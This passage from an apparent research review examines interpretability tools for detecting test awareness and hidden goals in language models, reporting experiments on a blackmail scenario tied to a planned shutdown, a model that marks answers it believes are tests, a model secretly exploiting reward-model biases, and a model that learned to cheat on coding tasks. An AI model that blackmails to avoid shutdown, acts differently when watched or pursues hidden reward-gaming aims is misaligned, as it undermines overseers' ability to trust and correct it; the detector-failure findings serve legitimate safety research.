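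The strongest causal evidence comes from the same study. In 180 runs across six versions of the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested 71% of the time and never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the middle layers. After this, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the others it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. These representations therefore influence the decision, but they account for only part of the good behaviour.

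This effect is spread over a whole response, as one would expect of a belief about the situation. But the researchers removed the directions at every position, including where the model was writing its decision. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model stored the belief while reading the emails and used it later, or formed it again as it wrote. The lens readings suggest that some relevant content is present early. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about an executive's affair and "survival" at the news that the same executive planned to shut the model down.

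### Checking the detectors against known labels

None of this establishes whether a detector is right about a particular conversation. So that they could check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

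The sign mostly behaved as intended. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to messages from real users. On a set of harmful requests, its rate rose from 5% to 94% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset.

The detectors were tested on whether they could predict the sign from activations that came before it. The best place to read these activations was just before the model began its reasoning. The sign appears only in the final answer, so predicting it from that earlier point would mean detecting information long before its visible effect. The table shows how often each method ranked a case with the sign above a case without it, where 0.5 is guessing.

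| Test set | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian-lens score | Best activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from real users | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Prompts built to vary cues of testing | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Prompts that trigger suspicion of a test | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None of these methods is reliable enough to judge a single conversation. The figures slightly overstate their performance, because the table shows the best of the ten probes and 22 lens scores that Donnelly and colleagues tried. On the puzzles, the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.97, so high scores there mean little.

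Other researchers had derived one probe direction from prompts that describe a test or real use. Its median score was 0.49, but adding it to the activations raised the rate of the sign on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%. So a direction can be useful for steering a belief even when it is useless for detecting it.

The labels are also limited, because the sign followed cues that a question comes from an exam and hardly appeared in scenarios like the blackmail test, even when the prompt stated that they were evaluations. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the detectors would pick up a model's suspicion that a situation is a trap. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, and they built every detector on the original model, so the detectors could not learn any changes the training had made to its representations.

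### Looking for a hidden aim

Researchers also know the goal of the model trained to please reward models, so they can check whether their methods find it. Its training text included an invented study that lists 52 biases of reward models, and further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on this model and found a feature for the biases in the invented study. The feature was active in all 100 short messages when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one without that format. The model seems to have learned to associate the goal with its role as the assistant, so that the representation is present even when there is no bias to exploit.

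They then built attribution graphs for some of the odd behaviours. After a poem, the model often added an unrequested rhyme about it, beginning with "And". Suppressing the bias features lowered the rate of these rhymes from about 48% to 12%. After the list of law schools, suppression lowered the share of answers that mentioned calling 911 from 42% to 6%, and the share that encouraged voting from 56% to 0%.

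Most of the influence on the word "chocolate", by contrast, came directly from features for recipes rather than through the bias features, although suppressing the bias features was still enough to change "chocolate" to "vegetables". Training can apparently turn part of an aim into a habit. Removing the aim's representation might then leave some of the behaviour in place, and a search for the aim might miss that behaviour.

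Lindsey and colleagues knew what the model was hiding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an investigator who didn't know could find out. They used an automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use various tools. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its habits exploited reward-model biases. With an NLA but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

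This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The NLA's own training text didn't mention the invented study, but the researchers had made the NLA from a copy of the audited model, which had learned about it. An NLA at a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one two-thirds of the way up mentioned only individual habits. When the auditor could search the text containing the invented study, it usually found the answer without the NLA, and adding the NLA didn't help further.

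The Jacobian lens gives a simpler sign of the same aim. At the start of a response, "reward" and "bias" were among its top 25 words even for "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the two cases where the Jacobian lens did. An auditor would have more trouble than the researchers, who knew which words to count, because these words appeared among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

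A second example shows how easy it is to read too much into such words. A different model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked it for a function to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. But these words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. They may reflect what the model had learned about cheating on code rather than an intention to deceive this user.

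In another comparison, automated auditors received six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented. An auditor with the Jacobian lens did about as well as one with an NLA on four transcripts, but much worse on the other two, which involved the Russian reply and the reward for even numbers. The correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, so the comparison mainly measures agreement with the NLA.

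Researchers had deliberately given the model its aim of pleasing reward models, and an implanted aim may be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour that arose without such training. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30.

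They built a prediction test from thousands of such experiments. A language model read the transcript and had to judge whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much.

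These tests cover the causes of a single response, which is narrower than a lasting goal, and the predictors could not intervene on the model. Still, the way the tools failed also matters for finding goals. Their outputs almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but among the changes that affected the behaviour, the NLA descriptions included the connection in only 0.6% of cases.
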